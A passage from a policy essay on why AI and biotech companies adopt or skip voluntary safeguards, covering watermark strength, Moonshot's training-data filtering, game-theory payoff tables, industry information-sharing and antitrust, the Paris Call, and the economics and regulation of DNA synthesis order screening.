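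Competition may now affect how strong companies make their watermarks. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it sets no numerical standard, which, as Desmarais notes, makes it hard to say whether textGrain complies. A developer that fears complaints about quality could make the watermark weaker. In the worked example, lowering the green share from 60% to 55% would cut detection in a 400-token passage from 95% to about 36%. Every text would still carry a watermark, so an auditor who checked only whether one existed would find no problem.

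### Moonshot's lower hacking score

Companies sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage that no law clearly requires. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

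Moonshot's model is worse at breaking into computers, and the company made that loss public. This is a sacrifice in a market where developers compete on test scores, but Moonshot probably expected to lose few customers. Most people who pay for a model want help with writing, research or ordinary programming, and may never notice the difference. A text watermark, by contrast, affects every long answer, including those from users who would rather hide that they used AI.

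Moonshot also had a stronger reason than most companies to change the training data, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Once it did so on 4 November, anyone could run the model without Moonshot's filters or monitoring. Knowledge the model never learned is harder to restore, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology in much smaller models. Even with the data removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the leading open-weight model on a broad index of capabilities by 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

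Moonshot gave up a modest amount of capability for a modest gain in safety. Defenders and attackers use many of the same hacking skills, so the 9.5-point drop partly measures how much less the model helps both groups. A model that scores 81% can still help an attacker far more than one that scores 33%, as the previous model did. To bring the risk back to that level, Moonshot might have had to give up most of the 57.5-point improvement, which would have given customers who use the model to find flaws in their own software good reason to choose a rival.

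## Why do the companies not simply adopt together?

A company that fears losing customers to a less careful rival could ask the rival to adopt the same safeguard. Whether the rival agrees and keeps its word depends largely on what it could gain by going without the safeguard.

### Two games with the same price

Suppose companies A and B can each adopt a safeguard with a nominal price of $200,000 a year and no integration cost. Each adoption lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both companies, which is worth $1 million a year to each of them. But users dislike the safeguard, so if only one company adopts it, customers worth $3 million a year move to the other. The table shows the yearly results in millions of dollars, with A's figure first.

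| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | +1.8, +1.8 | −2.2, +4.0 |
| A skips | +4.0, −2.2 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts, A makes $4 million by skipping and $1.8 million by adopting. If B skips, A breaks even by skipping and loses $2.2 million by adopting. Either way, A does $2.2 million better by skipping. The same is true for B, so neither adopts, although both would be better off if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A would skip even with proof that B had adopted, and even if the safeguard were free, skipping would still be $2 million better. A fine of more than $2.2 million for skipping would make adopting the better choice for both companies.

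Now suppose the safeguard is a mark on AI-generated images. It also costs $200,000 a year, and customers don't mind it. If only one company uses the mark, it is worth nothing because websites don't look for it. If both use it, it is worth $2 million a year to each.

| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | +1.8, +1.8 | −0.2, 0 |
| A skips | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to adopt only if the other does. If A thinks B will adopt with probability p, adopting is worth 2p − 0.2 million dollars to A on average, so A should adopt when p is above 10%. If integration took another $1 million of work, p would have to be above 60%. A therefore needs less trust in B when the safeguard is cheaper, and a reliable way to check on B can supply the rest.

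Each safeguard costs $200,000 and is worth $1.8 million to each company if both companies adopt it. Those figures alone don't show which game the companies are playing. Asking the companies wouldn't settle it either, because a company in the first game also gains when its rival adopts, so it has a reason to say it will join if everyone else does.

Both companies can have reason to adopt in the first game if it is repeated. Suppose each company adopts only as long as it believes the other does. A company that cheats makes $4 million a year until its rival finds out and drops the safeguard too, and nothing after that, while an honest company makes $1.8 million every year. If the rival finds out after one year, the cheat has earned less in total than an honest company by the end of the third year. If the rival takes three years to find out, the cheat stays ahead until the seventh. Verification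 deters cheating here because the rival can retaliate, but that threat is weak if the companies expect someone to win the AI race within a year or two.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more elaborate model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four cases, "Trust", both players would rather pause but each fears that the other won't, much as in the second table. In another, "Preemption", both race. When players expect the winner to have a greater advantage, there are fewer situations in which any agreement is rational.

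### What an agreement requires

Companies in an assurance game still have to agree on exactly what to adopt. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to help AI companies share information about risks. Its members signed an agreement to do so 20 months later, in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had spent the past year defining the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. Emailing a rival a list of jailbreaks takes almost no work, so nearly all of the effort was coordination.

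The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they learn, all related to safety or security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies but gives few details, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange has achieved.

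Members have also used the Forum to protect their profits. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information to detect rivals that use their models' answers to train cheap imitations. US officials have estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year. This gives each company an obvious private reason to cooperate, which many safeguards don't.

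Secrecy is a smaller problem for some measures than others. A company can explain how it checks new employees' backgrounds or arranges outside audits without revealing much. But a new alignment technique may also make a model more useful, so sharing it could help a competitor catch up. Legal liability is another concern. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if what they disclose can lead to penalties or require them to report to a regulator.

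Antitrust law makes some agreements between companies risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that US courts condemn an agreement between competitors that does nothing but limit output, whatever its motive. Courts treat other collaborations more leniently, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow AI development could look like a limit on output. Joint safety research carries much less legal risk if each company still sets its own timetable.

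US companies have also lacked official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, and had not issued one when the article appeared. In June 2026, the Forum's director told Congress that sharing security information depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

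In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

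A company can publish its system prompt without consulting anyone, so antitrust law doesn't explain why seven of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index keep theirs private. Antitrust law is a better excuse where rivals would jointly withhold something customers want, such as text without a watermark.

### Checking on rivals, and the companies outside

Some AI safeguards, such as data filtering, are hard to check without inside access. States faced the same problem with underground nuclear tests, which, as The New Indian Express notes, other countries could not detect from a distance. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left those tests out and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

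In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, from METR for example, with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to admitting such a team without waiting for its rivals. Some banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working on the premises.

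Such verification can cost far more than the safeguard it checks. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or a thousand times the nominal price in the two tables. One team can spread the cost by checking many safeguards, but no company would spend that much to verify a single cheap one. The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic.

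Companies outside an agreement can undo it. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index are therefore outside it, including all three Chinese ones. In the first game, a single company that stays out is enough to attract the customers who dislike a safeguard. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, but that would not oblige them to adopt anything. (Makers of synthetic DNA, who have a consortium for screening orders, also face competitors outside it.)

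A joint scheme can also draw objections from companies outside it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US body to test the most powerful models before release, modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up such a body themselves, without government oversight, by early 2027. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Gomez accepts the need for AI guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. His company competes with them, but the concern is reasonable. A test that costs $10 million per model would be a minor expense for Google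 but might keep a start-up out of the market.

### A shared mark for images

Image marks have avoided most of these problems. In May 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by its rival Google DeepMind, to images made with its products. It also kept attaching Content Credentials, which follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

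The two marks have different weaknesses. Content Credentials can describe where an image came from and how someone edited it, but a screenshot or an upload can remove them. SynthID changes the pixels themselves, so it is more likely to survive a screenshot, but it carries less information.

OpenAI also made its image products formally conform to the C2PA standard so that other platforms could read its records and pass them on. It reasoned that a mark is useful only if it survives beyond the platform where someone created the image. This situation resembles the second table, since each website that preserves and reads the marks makes them more valuable to everyone who adds them.

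Several conditions made adoption easier. The coalition had already written a specification, with OpenAI on its steering committee, and Google had a working watermark, so OpenAI didn't have to negotiate a new specification or invent a watermark. Users can't see the watermark, so most of them have little reason to switch to a competitor because of it. OpenAI also released a preview of a public tool that checks images for both marks, so outsiders can test whether the company is adding them. None of this required competitors to agree to withhold a product or delay a release.

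The success is still partial. At launch the tool covered only images made with OpenAI's products, although the company said it aimed to help make checks work across platforms. An image without a mark may still come from an AI, because people can strip the marks and some image generators never add them. OpenAI may also have acted partly because the EU's marking rule, then less than three months away, would have required it to mark its images anyway.

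### Pledges that depend on competitors

A promise to pause development if a model approaches dangerous limits is much harder to sustain, because pausing is expensive and a rival that carries on can take the lead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises, and the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The Institute's reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and undermining safety policies across the industry.

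Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That may explain the reviewers' harsh tone, but the pledges did change.

The episode suggests that companies won't reliably keep an expensive promise that their rivals haven't made, but it is much weaker evidence about cheap safeguards. A pause that cost OpenAI 5% of its annual revenue would cost about 12,500 times as much as either safeguard in the tables. A company could refuse to risk that much and still gladly spend $200,000. Anthropic, for example, started publishing its whistleblowing policy in the months before the Institute's report, although it had weakened its pledge to pause.

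The retreat can still make cheap measures less useful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs little compared with a pause, but the test protects people only if the company would act on a bad result.

A pledge that depends on what competitors do may be sincere or an excuse. In an assurance game, a sensible company should offer "we will if they will." In a prisoner's dilemma, a company can safely make the same offer because it expects that its competitors will never meet the condition. The offer is more credible if the company names the competitors, specifies what evidence would show that they have paused, and lets an outsider judge that evidence.

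Within 48 hours of Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it. They gave up nothing by doing so, although the endorsements look like progress in an assurance game. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei argues that regulation would be the most effective method because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Regulation would therefore also help if the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump responded within days by calling the fear of AI a "hoax".

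### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

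ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the terms, based on a statement from Macron's office. Developers of advanced models promise to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems. They also promise to add ways to shut the systems down and to strengthen internal oversight. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository, and improve early warnings about serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

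BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting. The news agency dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists none of these four countries among the signatories, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser.

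Several of these promises are nominally cheap, and standard test results would help companies in an assurance game see what their rivals are doing. But the declaration isn't binding, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French statement gives neither a timetable nor penalties. A company that gains by staying out therefore has little new reason to join. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

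Google's absence from the Call matters because OpenAI and Anthropic compete with it directly. Google does belong to the Forum and is helping to plan the new standards body, so its absence doesn't mean it refuses to coordinate. An early test of the Call is whether OpenAI, which did sign, adopts and publishes a written rule on notifying outside bodies of serious incidents. It lacked such a rule earlier in 2026.

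## What does the voluntary screening of DNA orders show?

The AI companies' joint promises are too recent to show how long such promises last or how many rivals join them. Companies that make DNA to order have a much longer record of such promises. Several leading firms formed a consortium in 2009 to check orders for dangerous material, and for about 15 years governments encouraged other companies to do the same without requiring it.

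### What the companies sell and what they check

A customer sends a DNA provider a genetic sequence, written as a string of letters, and the provider builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use this DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests, medicines and crops. Some companies also sell benchtop synthesizers, which let customers make DNA in their own laboratories.

DNA providers use software to compare each ordered sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they verify who the customer is. A match can be innocent, because vaccine developers need material from the pathogens they study, and the software can't settle such a case by itself. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the provider Ansa Biotechnologies, explains that after a match the company looks into the customer, the institution and the intended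 use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

### From good practice to a condition of funding

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals and showed that made-to-order DNA could be misused. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government issue guidelines, according to the genomics institute JCVI.

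The industry acted before the government did. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol that its members promise to follow. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and received 22 responses. The final version came out in October 2010, according to HHS's *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010). The government revised the guidance in 2023, but it remained voluntary.

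The White House framework of April 2024, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen orders. The main requirements took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, on 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

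The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, specialists described the rules differently. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the order had revoked the funding condition and left the way forward uncertain. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, wrote that companies serving federally funded researchers still had to screen. Small DNA companies were probably no surer of their duties than these specialists were. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that reversals between administrations could weaken the commercial incentive to screen, and urged Congress to write the funding condition into law.

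The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers, whereas the 2024 framework relied on their own statements that they complied. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

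The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a company that sells only to them has no duty to screen. Two bills in Congress would change that. S. 3741, introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and get the combined bill passed in the next Congress.

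The proposed EU Biotech Act would make screening compulsory. The UK has had voluntary guidance since 2024. The UK government's July 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, says officials have surveyed how many organisations follow the guidance and aim to decide within a year whether to give it legal force. The Straits Times reported in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* that ministers were considering amending existing law.

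### How many companies screen?

The non-profit IBBIS, which develops screening tools and standards, maintains a map of more than 700 DNA providers worldwide. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of them have screening that an outsider can identify. Yet Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that only 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

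Both figures can be right because the consortium's members account for most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, so a few large companies can screen most of the orders. If 70 of 700 providers screened and those 70 filled 80% of orders, 10% of providers would be screening 80% of orders. Some companies may also screen without announcing it.

The share of companies that screen matters more for security than the share of orders screened, because a person who wants to cause harm can choose a provider that doesn't screen. Honest customers place nearly all the orders, and which provider they use makes little difference to public safety. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the US think tank IFP, therefore sets its 2030 target as a share of companies. More than 80% should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

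If 80% of companies screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random company would be stopped 72% of the time. At 20% coverage, it would be stopped 18% of the time. Low coverage helps even less in IFP's model, where going from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing because a determined buyer can still easily find a company that doesn't screen. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% or 60%, partly because the risk of being reported then deters people from trying. If this is right, the first companies to adopt screening pay for it while adding very little safety, which gives other companies little reason to join them.

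Researchers have also placed test orders to see how providers respond. A 2025 study suggested that many providers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. IFP acknowledges that people in the field hotly debated the study's methods, but says that several unpublished studies, carried out with industry and government, support the general finding. Outsiders can't examine those studies, for good security reasons. The public evidence indicates that screening has serious gaps, but it isn't enough to establish a precise failure rate.

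This secrecy distinguishes DNA screening from the AI safeguards that auditors count. Publishing a whistleblowing policy benefits a company's staff and puts nobody at risk. A public list of DNA companies that screen would help responsible buyers, but IFP points out that it would also help people who want to avoid screening. A regulator that can inspect companies privately has an advantage here over a public scorecard.

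### Free software and expensive people

*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) listed the cost of developing screening tools among the barriers to adoption. That barrier has largely gone. Hovde and colleagues name three free tools for checking sequences and several commercial ones. IFP considers it no longer credible for a provider to say that checking sequences is too expensive or technically impossible.

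Checking customers costs roughly ten times as much per order. Staff have to look up the customer's employer, email address and publications, and search sanctions lists. In a 2026 preprint, summarised in the blog post *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), Acelas and colleagues compared people with five AI models on this work, using 41 customer profiles and simulated orders for sequences of concern. A manual check cost $14.04, or about 16 minutes' work at an assumed wage of $54 an hour. With AI help, the cost fell to $1.18, including the cost of a person's time to review the model's report. The best model passed 90% of the tests, compared with about 80% for the human screeners.

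The saving is impressive, but the trial was small, with only 41 invented orders. Gathering the information cost only $0.23 on average. If that figure and the $1.18 cover the same cases, the human review cost about 95 cents, which pays for roughly a minute of someone's time. A minute may be enough to check a professor at a well-known university, but checking an unfamiliar start-up would probably take longer. Acelas and colleagues want people to keep making the final decision.

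A hypothetical provider can be used to compare these costs with others. It fills 100,000 orders a year at an average of $200, for revenue of $20 million. One order in a hundred matches the list of dangerous sequences and needs a customer check. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes a cost of €100 for each flagged order, which is the figure in the table. RAND, a research institute, calls this conservative and notes that some companies report about $20.

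| Item | Yearly amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customer checks with AI help, at $1.18 | $1,180 | 0.006% |
| 1,000 customer checks by hand, at $14.04 | $14,040 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 customer checks at RAND's €100 | €100,000 | about 0.5% |
| One specialist on staff, at $150,000 | $150,000 | 0.75% |
| 1% of orders lost to quicker rivals | $200,000 | 1% |

Even the highest estimate of the checks' cost is small for this company. But someone has to judge the difficult cases, and a specialist's salary is the same whether there are 50 such cases or 1,000. A provider with $1 million in revenue would spend 15% of it on that salary. A small company can avoid hiring a specialist by buying the whole service from a screening firm, an option Hovde and colleagues call "compliance in a box".

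Lost orders are the largest item in the table. They are also the most speculative, because nobody has published how many customers leave over screening. The $200,000 is revenue, so the lost profit would be smaller. Gammack confirms that screening delays some orders and that a company occasionally has to turn business away. As DNA gets cheaper, a fixed screening cost takes a larger share of each sale. NTI's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* warned some years ago that this was pressuring companies to cut back their voluntary screening.

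Nearly all the providers and customers Hovde and colleagues interviewed said their biggest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Providers worried that they were spending more than their competitors. Scientists lost working time because they couldn't predict which orders a company would flag or what paperwork it would accept. This is a coordination problem, and a clear common standard could remove much of it without making either check cheaper. The interviewers favour mandatory screening and don't say how many people they spoke to, so their finding warrants some caution.

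DNA order screening comes close to an experiment on nominal price, because the software was once listed as a barrier and is now free. Coverage is still patchy, so cheaper software clearly hasn't been enough. The experiment is incomplete, though, because companies that use the free software still have to investigate the matches it finds.

### Who benefits from a screened order?

IFP gives two main reasons why more providers don't screen. The first is that providers consider the risk small, and there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The second is that the benefits of screening go almost entirely to other people. If someone did misuse a provider's DNA, investigators might never trace it back to the company. In the adoption condition, this means the company's own share of the harm, s, is close to zero.

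The consortium's members screen anyway, partly to protect the industry's reputation. Hovde and colleagues report that industry representatives fear even a near-miss could do great damage if the public blamed DNA companies for it. Each company therefore has a stake in its competitors' behaviour as well as its own.

Another reason to screen is access to customers. IFP spoke to a German provider that had started using a premium screening tool, although screening was voluntary in Germany, because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects that US requirements could spread screening abroad in this way without a treaty.

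Zakaria and colleagues add an explanation that has little to do with profit. Many providers in poorer countries have no screening rule to follow because their governments haven't yet considered one, and often nobody has opposed it. These providers may need information, a free tool and someone to call for advice more than the threat of a fine. Zakaria and colleagues suggest adopting screening in steps, so that a provider can begin with a simple check and improve it later.

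The campaign for screening also lacks people. IFP counts fewer than 50 worldwide who work on it full-time. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio in November 2026, Joshua, Janika and Tessa said that several crucial parts of the plan had no dedicated owner. As far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop machines, although their own 2030 target depends on it.

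### What would a mandate be worth?

In a December 2025 study, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that compulsory screening would bring the UK £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mostly by making pandemics and other biological incidents less likely. IFP puts the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures imply yearly costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million.

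The British government has not endorsed the estimate. When asked for the government's assessment, the minister Lord Vallance replied that the researchers had presented their study to his department, and that the department was monitoring uptake of the voluntary guidance. His full answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), mentions no plan to legislate.

RAND's study of the EU compares three policies with the current situation over ten years. The costs are compliance and "research loss", the value of legitimate research that screening delays, changes, prevents or drives abroad. The benefits are the expected reduction in harm from accidents and deliberate misuse. The model accounts for people who are turned away and try again, including with providers outside the EU.

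| Policy | Who would have to screen | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | €193 million |
| Condition on EU research funding and procurement | Suppliers to funded researchers | about €1.1 billion |
| EU-wide law | All providers in the EU market | about €4.6 billion |

The law comes out about 24 times better than voluntary guidance. RAND, much like IFP, attributes this to near-universal coverage, which leaves few gaps and deters people from trying. The funding condition is a compromise that provides about a quarter of the law's net benefit and does not cover privately funded work.

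Like the risk estimates for AI safeguards, these figures rest on probabilities that nobody can measure. RAND estimates that the law would bring €6 in benefits for every €1 of cost, so a net benefit of €4.6 billion would imply costs of about €920 million a year and benefits of about €5.5 billion. If the true benefits were a tenth as large, the law's costs would exceed its benefits by about €370 million a year, and the British estimate would also turn negative. If the true risk is ten times larger, both studies greatly understate the case for a law.

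RAND tested its model under a range of assumptions, and all three policies had positive net benefits even under conservative ones. It thinks it probably overestimated the costs, because it assumed €100 for each flagged order. The model's weakest inputs are its estimates of how much research would be delayed or leave the EU, which come from interviews and simplified assumptions. RAND treats the resulting break-even points as only indicative.

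Sentinel Bio commissioned the RAND study, and Sentinel Bio staff also wrote IFP's guide. RAND says its analysis is meant to inform policy without advocating a single outcome, and a funder's interest doesn't make its calculations wrong. But much of the public case for compulsory screening comes from people who were already working to bring it about, so an independent estimate by a finance ministry would be valuable.

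### Companies that ask for regulation

Gammack calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. Companies like his accept the expense and delays of screening, while a provider that skips the checks may win the order. He expects that some company will eventually put money first. He wants Congress to require screening nationwide, with audits and penalties, because he thinks the rule would otherwise still be voluntary in practice.

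Other providers agree with him. NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too. It was an easy request for the AI companies, since DNA providers would pay for the screening and the AI companies would gain some protection against misuse of their models.

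The providers' request for a mandate is more informative, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma that would like to adopt a safeguard should want a rule that binds its rivals. The request also serves the providers' own interests, since a mandate would add few costs for companies that already screen and many for their less careful competitors. That self-interest makes the request believable, but it doesn't show that the rule would be good for everyone else.

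### The case against a mandate

*Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulations take too long to write and are hard to update as the technology changes. It argues instead for voluntary guidelines and industry best practice, backed by government policies that encourage responsible behaviour.

Events have supported part of this argument. The US government took four years to turn its advisers' recommendation into voluntary guidance, and the 2026 policy was more than a year late. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is slow in a field where AI is changing how people design sequences. NTI proposes reviewing binding rules every two years. But guidelines have had well over a decade to work, and providers that follow them say they aren't enough.

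A second objection is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. Hopkins lists it among the policy challenges, but Hovde and colleagues think it unlikely here. About four companies control much of the bulk market, but dozens of smaller ones specialise in hard-to-make DNA, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free tools also help new companies, and regulators could ask for less paperwork from a start-up that works closely with each customer. These are good reasons to expect a modest effect. The danger would grow if a law required every company to employ its own specialist, because that would add a fixed cost.

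National laws also have limited effect unless other major centres of gene synthesis act too, as The Straits Times notes of British rules. IFP estimates that the United States, China and the EU together have about 70% of the roughly 200 providers of gene-length DNA, so a few governments could cover most of them. China alone has a third of the providers. By early 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it complied with the American framework, according to Hovde and colleagues, although others belong to the consortium and say they screen.

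Enforcement needs money and staff. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays experts' reactions to the November policy from *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the funds. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects the policy to give institutions' biosafety officers much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary, but wants more spent on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would also help in a natural pandemic.

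Screening may also become less useful as technology advances. Joshua and colleagues accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it a lower priority in that case, even though Sentinel Bio has long promoted it. This is a stronger objection to a law that fixes today's methods in detail than to a general duty to screen, if a regulator can update the technical standard.

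### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company that adds a safeguard faces much the same externality and pressure from rivals as a DNA provider that screens orders. The history of DNA screening therefore gives some reason to doubt that lower prices and voluntary promises will get the last AI developers to adopt safeguards. It also gives some reason for hope, since large DNA companies have screened for years without a law requiring it.

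The number of companies to persuade is a much smaller obstacle at the frontier of AI than it has been for DNA. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, while the IBBIS map shows more than 700 DNA providers, many of them small and in countries with no policy on screening. A dozen leading AI developers could meet in one room, and an inspector could visit all of them in a year. Those meetings and inspections would still miss people who publish or run open models.

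A single buyer's money will probably have less influence in AI than in DNA synthesis. The American funding condition works because many laboratories depend on federal grants and can't easily give them up. Chatbot companies have hundreds of millions of private users, so a government that bought only from careful developers would affect a smaller share of their sales.

The greatest advantage of DNA screening is that the check is well defined. NIST can keep a list of dangerous sequences, send test orders to a provider and count how many it catches. A few AI safeguards can be tested in a similar way. An auditor can measure how often a watermark detector recognises marked text, or search training data for documents that a filter should have removed. There is no comparable list for sycophancy or deception, and two competent testers could disagree about whether a model had passed. Even with a well-defined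 check, DNA providers named uncertainty about what counts as good enough as their biggest burden. That burden is likely to be greater for many AI safeguards, whose tests are much harder to specify. Before making these safeguards compulsory, a government would have to decide what a company must do to comply.

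## What do unpatched software flaws show?

A DNA provider with free screening software still has to pay people to investigate the matches. Ordinary computer security offers a fix that is closer to free. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take control of the machine. A *patch* is new code that repairs the flaw. The program's maintainers usually give it away, and installing it may take only minutes.

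Normally, someone reports a flaw privately and the maintainers write a patch before they tell the public. They often publish the patch and a description of the flaw on the same day. Customers can then protect themselves, but attackers also learn what was wrong and can search for machines that still run the old version. A machine stays exposed until its owner installs the patch.

Attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 through a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025), a review of research and industry reports, puts the number of people affected at 147 million and the settlement at $700 million. The settlement came to less than $5 a person, but it was far more than installing the patch would have cost.

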